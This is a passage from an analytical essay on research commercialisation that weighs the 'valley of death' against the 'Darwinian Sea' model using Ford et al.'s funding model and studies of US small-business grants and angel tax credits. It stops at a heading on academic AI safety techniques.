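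The solution is to state the selection criteria in advance. Griffing's criteria for GE were high margins and a factory that did not cost too much. They imply that a company will start with customers who pay a lot for a small number of units and approach price-sensitive customers later. GE did go from heart imaging to mammography and chest X-rays, as predicted. But Griffing described the criteria afterwards, so the case illustrates the idea but does not really test it. Watkins and Schlie propose that funders judge applicants partly by how likely the necessary complementary technologies are to arrive. This is closer to a test, because a funder could write down that judgement at the start and compare it with the results ten years later.

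The other objection is that survival in a market may not reflect social value. For example, Pelsoci estimated that every dollar ATP spent on the low-cost detector process would bring between $125 and $193 of benefits to patients and healthcare providers, not counting company profits. Yet GE had refused to fund the process alone. The estimate is probably too high. Pelsoci made it for ATP before the process was in use, and it depends on forecasts of how many extra machines hospitals would buy. It also counts only ATP's contribution as the cost. Using the full cost of the joint project would reduce the lower figure to about $57, and that still excludes the cost of the further development the process needed. Even if the true figure were a small fraction of that, the public would have gained from a project that GE's internal selection had rejected.

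Selection can also err in the other direction. Branscomb and Auerswald mention Webvan, an online grocer into which prominent investors put nearly $800 million. It went bankrupt in 2001. Investors had selected it, but too few customers had. Both groups also differ from the public as a whole, which may benefit from things that no individual customer will pay for.

Despite this objection, the Darwinian Sea can still be a correct account of which projects survive, even if the wrong ones do. But the objection means we cannot conclude that a project deserved to fail just because it failed. Branscomb and Auerswald did not draw that conclusion, since they thought the markets involved were inefficient.

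### Why the disorder might be useful

Although the interval is inefficient, Branscomb and Auerswald thought it would be a mistake to replace it with an orderly system. They called the sea's chaotic character "probably necessary". Nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work or what market might appear for it, so it helps to have many people trying different things. Disorder also lets people and money from unconnected places find each other. Branscomb later said that joining the two shores with a rigid, continuous institution would produce something like the Soviet economy.

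They also borrowed an argument from Robert Frosch, a former head of research at General Motors. Researchers benefit from working closely with other researchers, because they can combine different kinds of knowledge and think about the long term, but they also benefit from working closely with the people who make and sell products. Moving them closer to one group tends to move them away from the other, so Frosch thought no organisation could get both kinds of coordination exactly right.

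This is a good argument for having more than one route from research to use, but a less convincing defence of any particular amount of disorder. An inventor who spends a year looking for equipment that already exists nearby is not helping anyone discover a new market. Branscomb and Auerswald seem to have recognised this problem, since they interpreted the wide variety of funding arrangements partly as a sign that people had adapted to the difficulties and partly as a sign of how serious the difficulties were.

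### The sea in Japan

Japanese writers on technology management often use "Darwinian Sea" differently. KPMG's *Devil River, Valley of Death and Darwinian Sea*, first published in Forbes Japan in 2020, describes three successive barriers. A project crosses the devil river between basic research and product development, and the valley of death between product development and commercialisation. It then enters the Darwinian Sea, where it has to win customers and survive in the market.

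In Branscomb and Auerswald's American version, the sea replaces the valley as a picture of what happens before a product succeeds in entering a market. In the Japanese version, the sea comes after the valley, so both can be real. When nanoGriptech put its nose pads on Amazon, it was at the end of the American sea and the start of the Japanese one. Evidence of fierce competition after launch therefore supports the Japanese claim but has little bearing on the American one.

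The Japanese scheme also suggests that the main obstacle may change from stage to stage. *The Commercialization Process of Intellectual Property by New Technology Based Firms* (Kirihata, 2007) reports a survey of 47 unlisted Japanese companies that held or had applied for patents. The survey divided the path into basic research, product development and commercialisation, but did not use the names river, valley and sea. On a scale from 1 (steadily producing good results) to 4 (facing a significant number of difficulties), the average rose from 2.28 in basic research to 2.41 in product development and 2.66 in commercialisation. Companies that reported difficulties then chose one or more causes from a list.

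| Stage | Funding | People | Working out what customers want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 38% | 45% | 34% |
| Product development | 30% | 40% | 47% |
| Commercialisation | 30% | 53% | 50% |

Companies named people more often than funding at every stage, and they named funding most often in basic research, not in the middle. This fits the American version of the Darwinian Sea better than it fits a valley caused by lack of money. But only 29 to 40 companies answered for each stage, and all were still in business, so any that had failed for lack of money were left out. Kirihata also found the companies through a distance-learning programme for people starting technology businesses, so they may not be typical.

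KPMG expects the three barriers to blur together as more products depend on software, because companies can release a version, see how customers respond and revise it quickly. They would then be developing a product, launching it and competing for customers all at once, which is closer to Branscomb and Auerswald's Darwinian Sea.

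## Can funding fail at one stage only?

The usual reasons why companies spend too little on research apply at every stage, so they do not explain a valley, where funding dips between basic research and the market. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow predicted that the shortfall would be greatest in basic research. Funding would then rise steadily from basic research to the market.

Ford and colleagues built an economic model to work out what else has to happen. They concluded that someone must be paying for basic research without considering whether investors will want to continue it. That could be an inventor running up credit card debt or a university trying to please its alumni, but they suspected it was mainly the government. They published the model in *Research Evaluation* in 2009, with Thomas Beard as an additional author, and stated in the abstract that the valley occurs "only in the presence of"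 such funding.

The model explains how public money for basic research can produce a valley, but public money isn't the only cause, because private investors can produce one by themselves. A country with such a valley may also be getting more innovation than it would without one.

### Working backwards from the market

Ford and colleagues use three stages instead of Branscomb and Auerswald's five. Stage 1 is basic research, stage 2 is work on technical and economic feasibility, and stage 3 is commercial production. An entrepreneur needs an investment at each stage and earns nothing until the end of stage 3. The model has four ingredients:

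- V is the private value of the finished product, meaning what the entrepreneur can earn from it. It leaves out benefits that go to other people.
- I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the investments needed at each stage. Each is usually larger than the last.
- r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates of return that investors require. These can be very high. A Department of Energy guide told inventors to expect venture capitalists to want ten times their money within five years, which is about 60% a year.
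- P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the chances that each stage succeeds. A failure at any stage ends the project.

The calculation starts at the end. Suppose the first two stages have succeeded. The entrepreneur can now spend I₃, at a cost of I₃(1+r₃) including the investor's return, for a P₃ chance of receiving V. This is worth doing if P₃V is greater than the cost, or in other words if

V > I₃(1+r₃)/P₃

Dividing by P₃ accounts for the products that fail at stage 3. If 80% succeed, each success has to cover the cost of 1.25 attempts on average.

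Nobody would pay for stage 2 unless they expected to go on to stage 3, so at stage 2 the product has to be valuable enough to cover both. The stage 2 cost is divided by P₂P₃, because both stages have to succeed before any money comes in:

V > I₃(1+r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1+r₂)/(P₂P₃)

By the same reasoning, an investor will start the project at stage 1 only if

V > I₃(1+r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1+r₂)/(P₂P₃) + I₁(1+r₁)/(P₁P₂P₃)

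The required value falls as the project advances, because money already spent no longer affects the decision. So if a project was worth starting, it is worth continuing as long as each stage succeeds and nothing else changes. Under these conditions, profit-seeking investors who can foresee every stage will not stop funding a project partway through.

Some investors reason like this. Ford and colleagues quote an angel investor whose group asks venture capitalists whether they might fund a company later, and declines to invest if they say no.

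### A worked example

Suppose the three stages cost $1 million, $5 million and $30 million, and set the interest rates to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Stage | Cost ($m) | Chance of success | Cost per finished product ($m) | Value needed to go ahead ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | 1 | 20% | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 2. Feasibility | 5 | 50% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 3. Production | 30 | 80% | 37.5 | 37.5 |

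Suppose stage 2 becomes harder to fund, and investors there start to require a 60% return. The stage 2 cost per finished product rises from $12.5 million to $20 million. The value a project needs to get funded rises to $57.5 million at stage 2 and $70 million at stage 1. Investors will no longer start a project worth $65 million, though they would still fund it at stage 2 if it got that far. The trouble at stage 2 therefore causes a shortage of basic research, and no inventor is left with a promising result that can't get funding.

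A project worth $45 million to investors and $90 million to society as a whole can fail to find funding at the middle stage alone, as in Ehlers's drawing of the valley. Stage 1 requires a value of $62.5 million, so no investor would fund it, but a public funder that counts everyone's benefits would. If the research succeeds and the public funder, whose job is to support basic research, stops there, investors will turn down stage 2, which requires a value of $50 million. They would fund stage 3, which requires only $37.5 million, if someone else had paid for the feasibility work and it had succeeded.

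A fairly small grant, $2 million, would let investors break even at stage 2. A project that reaches stage 3 is worth 0.8 × 45 − 30 = $6 million to them. A project at stage 2 has a 50% chance of reaching stage 3, so going ahead is worth $3 million to them but costs $5 million. For society, the expected net benefit of going ahead at stage 2 is $16 million after all remaining costs. In practice, though, the funder would have to learn the size of the shortfall from people with an interest in overstating it.

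These investors have plenty of money. They turn the project down because they would collect only half of its value. So although the picture is the valley of death, the reason for it is the value capture that Branscomb and Auerswald emphasised. (A safety technique that is worth more to the public than to an AI developer could get stuck in the same way.)

### A thousand imaginary projects

Ford and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 projects, drawing the costs, chances of success and values at random. Every project was worth more to society than to its investors. They compared four cases. In the first, a planner who counts all the benefits makes every decision. In the second, profit-seeking investors do. The third adds an extra risk premium at stage 2 to the second case. In the fourth, a non-commercial funder pays for stage 1 of every project worthwhile to society, and investors make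 the later decisions.

| Who decides | Started | Funded at stage 2 | Funded at stage 3 | Innovations | Chance that a worthwhile project gets stage 2 funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% |
| Investors | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 100% |
| Investors, with extra risk premium at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 100% |
| Non-commercial funder at stage 1, then investors | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 72% |

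The percentages include only projects that succeeded at stage 1. In the last case, 164 did, and investors funded 118 of them, leaving 46 in the valley.

The paper's text gives the increase in innovations from adding the non-commercial funder as 38 to 52, but in this table those are the numbers of projects funded at stage 3. Innovations rise from 27 to 38. The conclusion is the same, but the increase is a little over 40% instead of a little under.

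The exact numbers mean very little, because Ford and colleagues chose the distributions for illustration and did not fit them to real projects. Other distributions could have produced 30% or 95% instead of 72%. The pattern is more reliable because it follows from the algebra. The simulation illustrates the model but provides no evidence that real investors behave this way.

### Does public funding "create" the valley?

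The mixed system, the only case with a valley, produces more innovations than either case with investors alone. The last column, where investors alone score 100% and the mixed system scores 72%, doesn't reflect this. Investors alone score 100% because they never start 492 of the 834 worthwhile projects, and a project that never starts can't fail to get funding at stage 2.

Public funding therefore creates the valley, but only in a limited sense, because most of the stranded projects would otherwise have stopped earlier, before anyone did the research. Ending the public funding would remove the valley but reduce innovations from 38 to 27. Paying for the stranded projects to continue would also remove it and raise innovations to the planner's 53.

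Ford and colleagues argue that the case for public investment at stage 1 also applies at stage 2, and that moving some public money from stage 1 to stage 2 would shrink the valley. In slides about the model, they write that the profit motive "is not ready for the handoff" from the social motive. They say they are not criticising public funding of basic research, though they call the valley a possibly inevitable result of it.

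Funding stage 2 would probably shrink the valley, but that is the wrong target, because a government could also shrink it just by funding less basic research. The better test is whether a dollar produces more at stage 2 than it would have at stage 1, which the slides leave as the next step for research. In the worked example, stage 2 funding looks very good. Without the $2 million grant, the public funder's first $1 million buys a result that nobody develops. If the funder commits to the grant from the start, the whole project has an expected net benefit to society of $2.2 million. However, the model values basic research only for the product it leads to, and not for helping other scientists, so it is likely to undervalue stage 1.

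Making academics work only on things that investors will later want would also avoid stranded projects, but *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a reason not to. In its model of research in several stages, universities are valuable early on because they commit to letting scientists pursue their own interests, while companies have the advantage later because they can direct scientists towards the work with the highest payoff. If the model is right, funding research without looking ahead is part of what makes early research productive, and some stranded projects are a result of funding it that way.

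### Why investors might avoid the middle

So far, the investors in the model have known as much about stage 2 as about any other stage. Ford and colleagues drop this assumption in a second model, where each investor chooses an area of expertise on a line from 0 (pure science) to 1 (pure commerce). Investors are worse at judging projects further from their own position, so they charge a premium that rises with the square of the distance. They choose the position that makes a typical project cheapest to fund over its whole life, so they tend to settle near the stage where they expect to spend the most.

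With the costs and chances from the worked example, and stage 2 halfway along the line, investors' best position is 0.7. If the government pays for all the basic research, investors no longer have any reason to understand it, and their best position moves to 0.875. Their distance from stage 2 nearly doubles, and the premium they charge there becomes about three and a half times as large. Public funding at stage 1 would then send more projects to stage 2 and also make that stage more expensive.

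An investor could also learn a second kind of expertise, but stage 2 investments are often too small to repay the fixed cost. Stage 2 also tends to need both scientific and business expertise, so an investor might have to pay for both. If this explanation is right, the valley should be shallower in industries where the middle stage is mostly technical or mostly commercial, which could be tested by comparing industries.

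This second argument is weaker than the first. It requires public money to replace research that private investors would otherwise have paid for, and they would never have funded much of basic research. Ford and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect could go the other way. More publicly funded discoveries mean more projects reaching stage 2, which could make it worthwhile for investors to specialise there.

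### What if the investor learns something?

In the first model, the value of the product is fixed and known from the beginning, and people learn only whether each stage succeeded. Real research is less predictable. In a footnote, Ford and colleagues give the example of Post-it notes, which came from a failed attempt to make a strong glue. A company might well decline to develop an accidental by-product like this, but they argue that the model's logic still holds because investors act on their expectations, which cannot include accidents.

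But investors can expect surprises without knowing which ones they will get. In the worked example, suppose nobody knows the private value at first, and the basic research will show it to be either $85 million or $45 million, with equal chances. The value to society is again twice the private value. Investors start the project because the chance of the higher value justifies spending the first $1 million. If the value turns out to be $45 million, they drop the project at stage 2, although continuing would have been worth $16 million to society and they would have paid for stage 3 if stage 2 had been completed. The project is then in the valley even though no public money has been spent.

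Venture capitalists routinely start projects they expect to drop. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of paying $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. An early experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10% and its expected profit to $890. The experiment is therefore worth up to $89 to investors, even though they will stop there nine times out of ten. They are right to stop, because a bad result means the project can't succeed. A high number of abandoned projects therefore doesn't by itself show that there is a valley of death.

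Cheap experiments also affect which projects investors start funding. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe a "spray and pray" approach, in which venture capitalists give a little money to many start-ups and are more likely to abandon them. This approach favours ideas that investors can test quickly and cheaply, and has reduced complex technologies' relative share of innovation.

### What if the money dries up?

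The first model also assumes that one investor pays for every stage and that capital markets stay steady. In practice, start-ups often need new investors as they grow, and those investors may disappear for reasons unrelated to the start-up.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show how rational investors can abandon a sound company midway. If investors expect that nobody will fund the company next year, a buyer can offer less for it because it will have few alternatives. The lower price can make investing today a bad deal, so investors stay away and the company closes. The best companies still get funded because they are worth the investment even at the lower price.

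A richer investor would help only if it were rich enough never to need anyone else, because otherwise it would face the same bad deal at each stage. If a company needs $5 million a period and the required return is 10%, the investor would have to set aside $50 million. Investors could instead provide more money at the start, but they would then lose the chance to stop after a bad result. That chance is worth most in the most innovative companies, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect those companies to suffer most.

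Ford and colleagues could reply that investors who foresee a later funding shortage will not start the project. That is true if the shortage is certain, but if it is only possible, many projects are still worth starting, and some will run out of money before they are finished.

The end of the technology bubble provides some evidence that this happens. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, studied companies outside information technology whose investors also held internet companies. These companies' chances of raising further money fell significantly more than those of other companies outside the sector. Weaker companies might have chosen those investors, so Townsend also compared different investors in the same company. Those with more money in internet companies were less likely to keep funding it.

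Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimates that 40% of US start-ups that first raised venture capital between 2005 and 2015 shut down even though continuing would have been worth the cost, and that half of these would have reached an acquisition or a share listing with continued funding. Nobody can observe what a closed company would have done, so these figures depend heavily on Parry's model. They also include companies that closed at later stages, not only in the middle.

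Fear of a future funding shortage can make a start-up falter in the middle stage while it still has cash. Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, used news articles to estimate how likely start-ups were to have trouble raising money in future. Among start-ups that had recently raised money, a 10-percentage-point rise in this likelihood led to 8% fewer patents and a higher failure rate.

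Booms have the opposite effect, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that very novel technologies may need one to survive their early years. In earlier work, they found that start-ups funded in booms were more likely to fail, but the successful ones were worth more and produced more patents. Plentiful private money may therefore bring both more failures and more valuable innovations, much as public money does in the simulation.

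## Is there less money in the middle, and does adding money help?

A valley of death is possible in theory, but real projects may not fall into one. To find out, some researchers have added up the money that reaches each stage, and others have compared funded projects with similar unfunded ones. Adding up the money is easier, but it cannot show whether the unfunded projects would have succeeded with funding.

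### Counting the money in 1998

By Branscomb and Auerswald's count, US companies, governments, universities, angel investors and venture capital firms put $266 billion into research and new firms in 1998. They estimated that between $5.4 billion (2%) and $37.5 billion (14%) of this went to early-stage technology development, the work that turns an invention into a business case.

| Source | All funding ($bn) | Early-stage, low estimate ($bn) | Early-stage, high estimate ($bn) |
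|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 149.7 | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| Federal government | 72.1 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Angel investors | 20.0 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| Venture capital | 16.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Universities' own funds | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| State governments (1995) | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 265.9 | 5.4 | 37.5 |

Branscomb and Auerswald had to guess what fraction of each larger total was early-stage work. For the low corporate estimate, they began with the $112.7 billion that the 200 or so largest corporate spenders devoted to research. In a small sample of such companies, about 9.4% of research took place in central laboratories, which have more freedom than divisional laboratories to work outside the existing business. Applying that share gave about $11 billion for central laboratories. Branscomb guessed from his experience at IBM that 15% of this work was early-stage, which gave $1.7 billion. For the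 high estimate, they counted half of what companies reported as basic research and a third of what they reported as applied research. They called the first fraction arbitrary and thought the second was probably too generous.

The other estimates also depend on what is counted or assumed. The low federal figure counts only the Advanced Technology Program and the small-business grant programmes, which exist to fund this kind of work. The high federal figure counts half of civilian applied research in relevant fields, plus small shares of basic research and development. The high figure for angel investors assumes 20,000 technology start-ups a year each raise $500,000. Booz Allen Hamilton, using interviews with companies, put corporate early-stage spending at about $13 billion, so the true figure may be closer to the high estimate.

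Whether these figures show a dip in the middle depends on how early-stage work is defined. Branscomb and Auerswald's figures for basic research add up to about $32 billion. On the low estimate, early-stage work received about a sixth as much, which looks like a deep valley. On the high estimate, it received more than basic research, so there is no dip. Both estimates come largely from the same surveys, so a change of definition is enough to produce this difference.

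Even an exact figure would measure only the supply of money, not the need for it. The estimates also cover a single year, so they can't show whether the middle was getting better or worse funded. They don't support the Darwinian Sea model either, because it doesn't predict how much money there should be in total.

Only about 3 to 5% of venture capital went to early-stage work, yet by 2002 venture firms held more than $70 billion that they had raised but not yet invested, nearly twice the high estimate of all early-stage funding in 1998. Several leading firms were returning money to their investors early.

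This is evidence against the idea that projects stop because the economy as a whole lacks money. But a defender of the valley of death model could argue that money may still have been scarce where it was needed. The median venture deal was about $7 million, while entrepreneurs had trouble raising sums of up to $2 million. Hans Severiens of the Band of Angels explained that venture funds had grown much larger without hiring many more staff, so they had to put more into each deal. The Darwinian Sea model also predicts idle money alongside unfunded projects, because of the information gap.

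### Does spending dip at the applied stage?

Ferguson's doctoral dissertation, *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death* (2014), compared what politicians believe about the valley with what universities and companies spend. Ferguson searched the Congressional Record from 1991 to 2013 and found 84 passages that applied the phrase "valley of death" to innovation, all from 2001 or later. Speakers blamed a shortage of funding in 73% of the passages, and most of these placed the shortage in the middle stages of development. Speakers blamed market factors, such as risk or limited demand, in 24%.

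Ferguson then used surveys by the National Science Foundation to calculate average annual spending from 1998 to 2011, in 2005 dollars.

| | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | $20.1bn (76%) | $5.2bn (20%) | $1.2bn (4%) |
| Companies | $8.6bn (4%) | $38.1bn (19%) | $159.6bn (77%) |
| Both together | $28.7bn (12%) | $43.4bn (19%) | $160.8bn (69%) |

In dollars, combined spending by universities and companies goes up at each step, and applied research receives about one and a half times as much as basic research. A graph of the percentages still looks just like the usual drawing of the valley, because the line for universities falls from left to right, the line for companies rises, and they cross at applied research, where both are low. The graph doesn't show combined spending because each line gives shares of a different total, and companies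 spent nearly eight times as much as universities.

Ferguson then left out university research that was never likely to produce an invention. To estimate spending on the rest, he multiplied the average number of inventions that universities disclosed each year, 14,798, by the size of an average federal grant, $397,102, to get about $6 billion. He assumed that this money was split among the three categories in the same proportions as all university research. On these figures, companies outspend universities in every category, so Ferguson concluded that the middle stage is not special. In his view, companies leave most university inventions undeveloped because the expected returns are too low, which he took as support for the Darwinian Sea.

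The dollar totals are good evidence against the popular claim that applied research gets less money than the stages on either side, but weaker evidence against the more careful claim that money is scarce relative to need. Suppose $29 billion of basic research produces inventions that need $60 billion of applied research. Spending $43 billion on applied research would then leave a $17 billion shortfall, even though applied research got more money than basic research.

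Ferguson's gap also varies by stage much more than he suggests. On his adjusted figures, companies spend about twice as much as universities on basic research, 32 times as much on applied research and 600 times as much on development. Companies spend more at every stage, but even that depends on assuming one average grant per invention. Ferguson pointed out that the university figure would have to double before the result changed, but two grants per invention would double it, which doesn't seem far-fetched.

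Using these categories is also a problem because a company's applied research mostly goes into improving its own products, so a university inventor can't count on any of the $38 billion. Ferguson acknowledged that the surveys don't connect spending to how far a particular product has developed. He also had no data on the expected returns of the inventions that companies turned down. He arrived at the Darwinian Sea model by ruling out only one version of the valley of death. He recommended a separate set of grants to make promising university inventions less risky for companies, so he evidently thought some money in the middle would help if it went to the right projects.

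### Where projects stop inside one company

Another approach is to follow projects in a company that can afford to finish them. Osawa and Miyazaki (2005), in *An Analysis of R&D Project Performance from Research to Commercialization*, did this at Osawa's employer, Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer whose products range from industrial materials to car parts. They took non-exploratory research projects from 1997 to 2002 and asked project leaders what had happened to those that had ended by 2004. They don't give the number of projects.

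A project had to pass three stages. Technology transfer meant a business unit took over the technology. Commercialisation meant the unit sold a product in more than sample quantities. Commercial success meant the product met sales and profit targets within five years.

| Hurdle | Passed, of those that reached it | Passed, of all projects | Failures with technical causes | Failures with market causes |
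|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer | 56% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Commercialisation | 73% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| Commercial success | 57% | 24% | 33% | 67% |

Among the projects that failed before transfer for technical reasons, two-thirds didn't perform well enough and one-third cost too much. Other projects failed because the expected demand never appeared, the market was too small, or customers wouldn't pay extra for better performance. Electronics projects tended to fail on performance, while projects for cars more often had trouble with cost, since carmakers wouldn't pay much more for a slightly better part. Many communications projects had relied on forecasts made before the technology bubble burst.

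So about three-quarters of the projects fell short of commercial success, even though the company had its own research budget, factories and sales force. This makes a high failure rate weaker evidence of a shortage of money. The middle hurdle was also the easiest of the three to clear, which we would not expect if projects were especially likely to fail there. The causes of failure are close to what the Darwinian Sea predicts, because performance, cost and demand are selection criteria.

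However, Osawa and Miyazaki could easily have missed a lack of money. They sorted the reasons for failure into technical problems, market factors and "others", but a project that missed its performance target might have met it with a larger budget. They also studied only projects that the company had already chosen to fund, and a start-up with an equally good technology might never have found funding.

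Information may matter too. In the same study, failed projects in markets that Sumitomo Electric didn't know well ran longer before managers stopped them, which Osawa and Miyazaki attributed to a lack of information and know-how. Shinozaki (2010), in *Transfer of Knowledge from Research and Development in the Petrochemical Industry*, similarly traced the valley of death in chemical companies to problems in passing on knowledge. The valley was relatively common where research took place only at separate sites, and Shinozaki suggested that these companies relied too heavily on sending information instead of moving people. This fits Branscomb and Auerswald's argument that trust and people are scarce as well as cash, though Shinozaki studied only one industry.

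### Firms that just won a grant and firms that just missed

The success rate of firms that receive grants is weak evidence that the grants helped. For example, in a review of the US small-business grant programme, Cohen (2026) reports that roughly a third of the firms funded by the National Institutes of Health went on to obtain trademarks or regulatory clearance. Some of them would have done so without a grant, but we can't tell how many from this figure alone.

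Economists often estimate an award's effect by comparing only the applicants close to the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all winners with all losers wouldn't isolate the effect, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with. Suppose a competition has money for two awards. The second-ranked applicant wins and the third-ranked one doesn't, but they are probably about equally good. If, over many such competitions, the applicants just above the cutoff do much better afterwards than those just below it, the award is the likely reason.

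Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, applied this method to small firms that had sought grants from the US Department of Energy. Firms first competed for a grant of about $150,000. The winners could apply about nine months later for a second grant of about $1 million.

The first grant about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), reported a rise from 10% to 19%. The grant also greatly increased patents and revenue. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 summary of this research, Howell adds that the grant improved firms' chances of survival and did not, on average, displace private money.

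This is the best evidence for the valley of death. It supports the premises that some worthwhile projects stop for lack of money and that more money would carry them further. But a first grant doesn't get most firms to venture capital. If 100 firms near the line win one, about nine more of them raise venture capital than would have without it, and 81 still don't. Some of the 81 may have found other investors or lived on sales.

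A $150,000 grant is small to investors who manage millions, but Howell concluded that it helps by paying for a prototype, which shows whether the technology works. Investors might also treat the award as a certificate of quality, because government experts chose the firm. If that explained the effect, the department could get the same result by publishing a list of winners without paying them, but Howell concluded that it probably does not.

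The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money, which fits this conclusion but doesn't prove it. Such firms are often little known as well, so a certificate might also help them most. Later work on wages is better evidence that these firms were short of cash. According to NBER, Howell and J. David Brown found that winning firms used part of the grant to pay employees, especially those who had been there longest. The firms seem to have been financing themselves partly by promising staff more pay later.

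Howell's result also fits the Darwinian Sea, because a prototype gives investors something to judge. The venture capitalists could easily have paid $150,000 for a prototype themselves, but they didn't know which firms deserved it. The grant relieved both the firms' lack of money and the investors' lack of information, so we can't tell from the result which shortage was more basic.

The second grant was more than six times as large and had no measurable effect, apart from a small increase in patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. Part of the reason was that many of the most promising firms didn't apply. Almost 40% of first-grant winners didn't seek a second grant, and a disproportionate share of them had raised venture capital. A firm could not apply if it had changed its business strategy or if investors owned more than half of it.

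The extra $1 million from a second grant did not help the remaining firms, which is evidence against the view that money alone carries projects across the valley of death. The Darwinian Sea model fits this result better. Once a prototype has settled a question for investors, a second grant cannot settle it again, and a rule against changing strategy penalises the adaptable firms that should survive under this model. But the result applies only to firms that still wanted a second grant, and different rules might have attracted firms that could have made better use of it.

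Both findings also apply mainly to energy firms near the cutoff for winning a grant. Cohen describes private markets for energy technology as thin, with high technical uncertainty and long development times, so early grants may do more there than in software. Comparing winners with losers cannot show what would happen if the whole budget grew, since a larger budget might drive up researchers' wages or fund worse applicants. Dugoua (2025) has designed a study of that question that uses windfalls in the Energy Department's research funding to estimate the effect on patents and doctoral dissertations.

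### When a smaller grant did more

The US Air Force also awards small-business grants. Until 2018, it specified what it wanted in each call, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. That year it added open calls, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation*, a causal study by Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), compared the two kinds of call. The Journal of Political Economy published it in 2025.

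They again compared applicants near the funding cutoff. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget determined how many proposals won, so an evaluator could not easily ensure that a favourite won. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these grants before.

| Outcome after the award | Open call | Conventional call |
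|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | up 11.4 percentage points | no significant effect |
| Venture capital | up about 12 points | no effect |
| At least one patent | up 8.9 points | no positive effect |
| More grants from the same programme | no effect | some increase, weakly significant |

The open grants were also much smaller, about $50,000 for three months' work against $150,000 for nine months in the conventional programme. This shows that a larger grant can achieve less if its terms are wrong, but not that small grants are better, since the programmes differed in other ways too. The estimated effects are imprecise, so their exact sizes matter less than the difference between the programmes, which held up in many alternative versions of the analysis.

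The open calls attracted firms that were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley and to have already raised venture capital, so the results might reflect better applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this using 507 firms that had applied to conventional calls and later applied to an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points and their chance of an unusually original patent by about 11. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant after controlling for firm characteristics and technology, so differences between applicants may explain part of that result. Howell and colleagues also found that conventional awards led to more patents when the call was less specific.

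Howell and colleagues think the open calls worked because firms knew about useful technologies that the military didn't know about. A firm with an open award could also show investors that a very large customer was interested. Their example is Anduril, a defence start-up founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. Anduril already had venture capital when it won the award, so it probably benefited more from the introduction to the customer than from the cash.

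In this account, an open award is partly a signal to investors that a particular buyer might want the firm's product. This need not conflict with Howell's conclusion about the Energy Department, which concerned the award as a certificate, a sign that experts think well of the firm. Howell and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of European research grants by Santoleri and others, who found, as Howell had, that the money mattered and the certificate did not.

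Howell and colleagues point to "SBIR mills" to explain why the conventional grants failed when the Energy Department's first grants succeeded. Critics use the term for firms that live on government research grants and have little interest in selling a product. In 2019 about half of the Energy Department's winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense. The Energy Department's calls were also less specific. According to NBER, grants in both departments seem to displace private investment at larger firms that win many of them. Glenn Fong had a similar fear about the Advanced Technology Program.

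The conventional calls are strong evidence against the idea that more money is enough to get projects across the valley. Their winners received three times as much as the open winners and got no further with customers or investors. The Darwinian Sea model fits this result better, because in it information is scarce and products change as their makers learn about the market. A firm that has to replace silver paint on an aircraft can't look for a better use of its technology. Still, nobody would have predicted from the model that conventional grants would achieve nothing, since they too paid for work that could have shown investors whether a technology was feasible. Perhaps investors didn't care, because each technology had been specified for a single buyer.

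### Adding private money instead

Governments can also try to increase private funding through the tax system, as the House Science Committee recommended in 1998. Most US states and more than 14 countries now offer tax credits to angel investors. According to NBER's summary of a study by Howell and four co-authors, the American credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% and the number of angel investors by 32%, but did not appear to lead to more high-tech firms or more jobs.

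Company insiders and relatives of the founder often claimed the credit on money they would have invested anyway, so some of the apparent increase in investment wasn't new. The rest tended to go to firms with relatively low growth. Professional investors hardly responded, because their profits come from a few very successful companies. One angel told the researchers, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." If an angel hopes that one company in twenty will return fifty times the stake, getting back a fraction of the stake hardly affects which company the angel chooses.

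This result weakens the premise that projects stop because private money is scarce, at least where the extra money comes through a general subsidy. It fits angel investors' complaint, reported by Jeff Sohl, that they had capital but too few good projects. A tax credit only makes investing cheaper, whereas a prototype grant can also make good projects easier to recognise.

The source of the money also matters. Howell and another group of colleagues linked grant records from 22 universities to tax, patent and publication records to see how researchers fared when federal funding in their field fell. Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, but their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. If only the amount of money mattered, both should have fallen. The difference seems to be partly because researchers turned to companies for funding. Federal agencies usually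 claim no rights to the results of research they fund, while companies use contracts to secure those rights, which is the value capture that Branscomb and Auerswald described. The inventions could still reach the market, but more likely through the company that had funded the research than through a start-up founded by the researcher.

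## How have academic safety techniques reached deployed AI systems?

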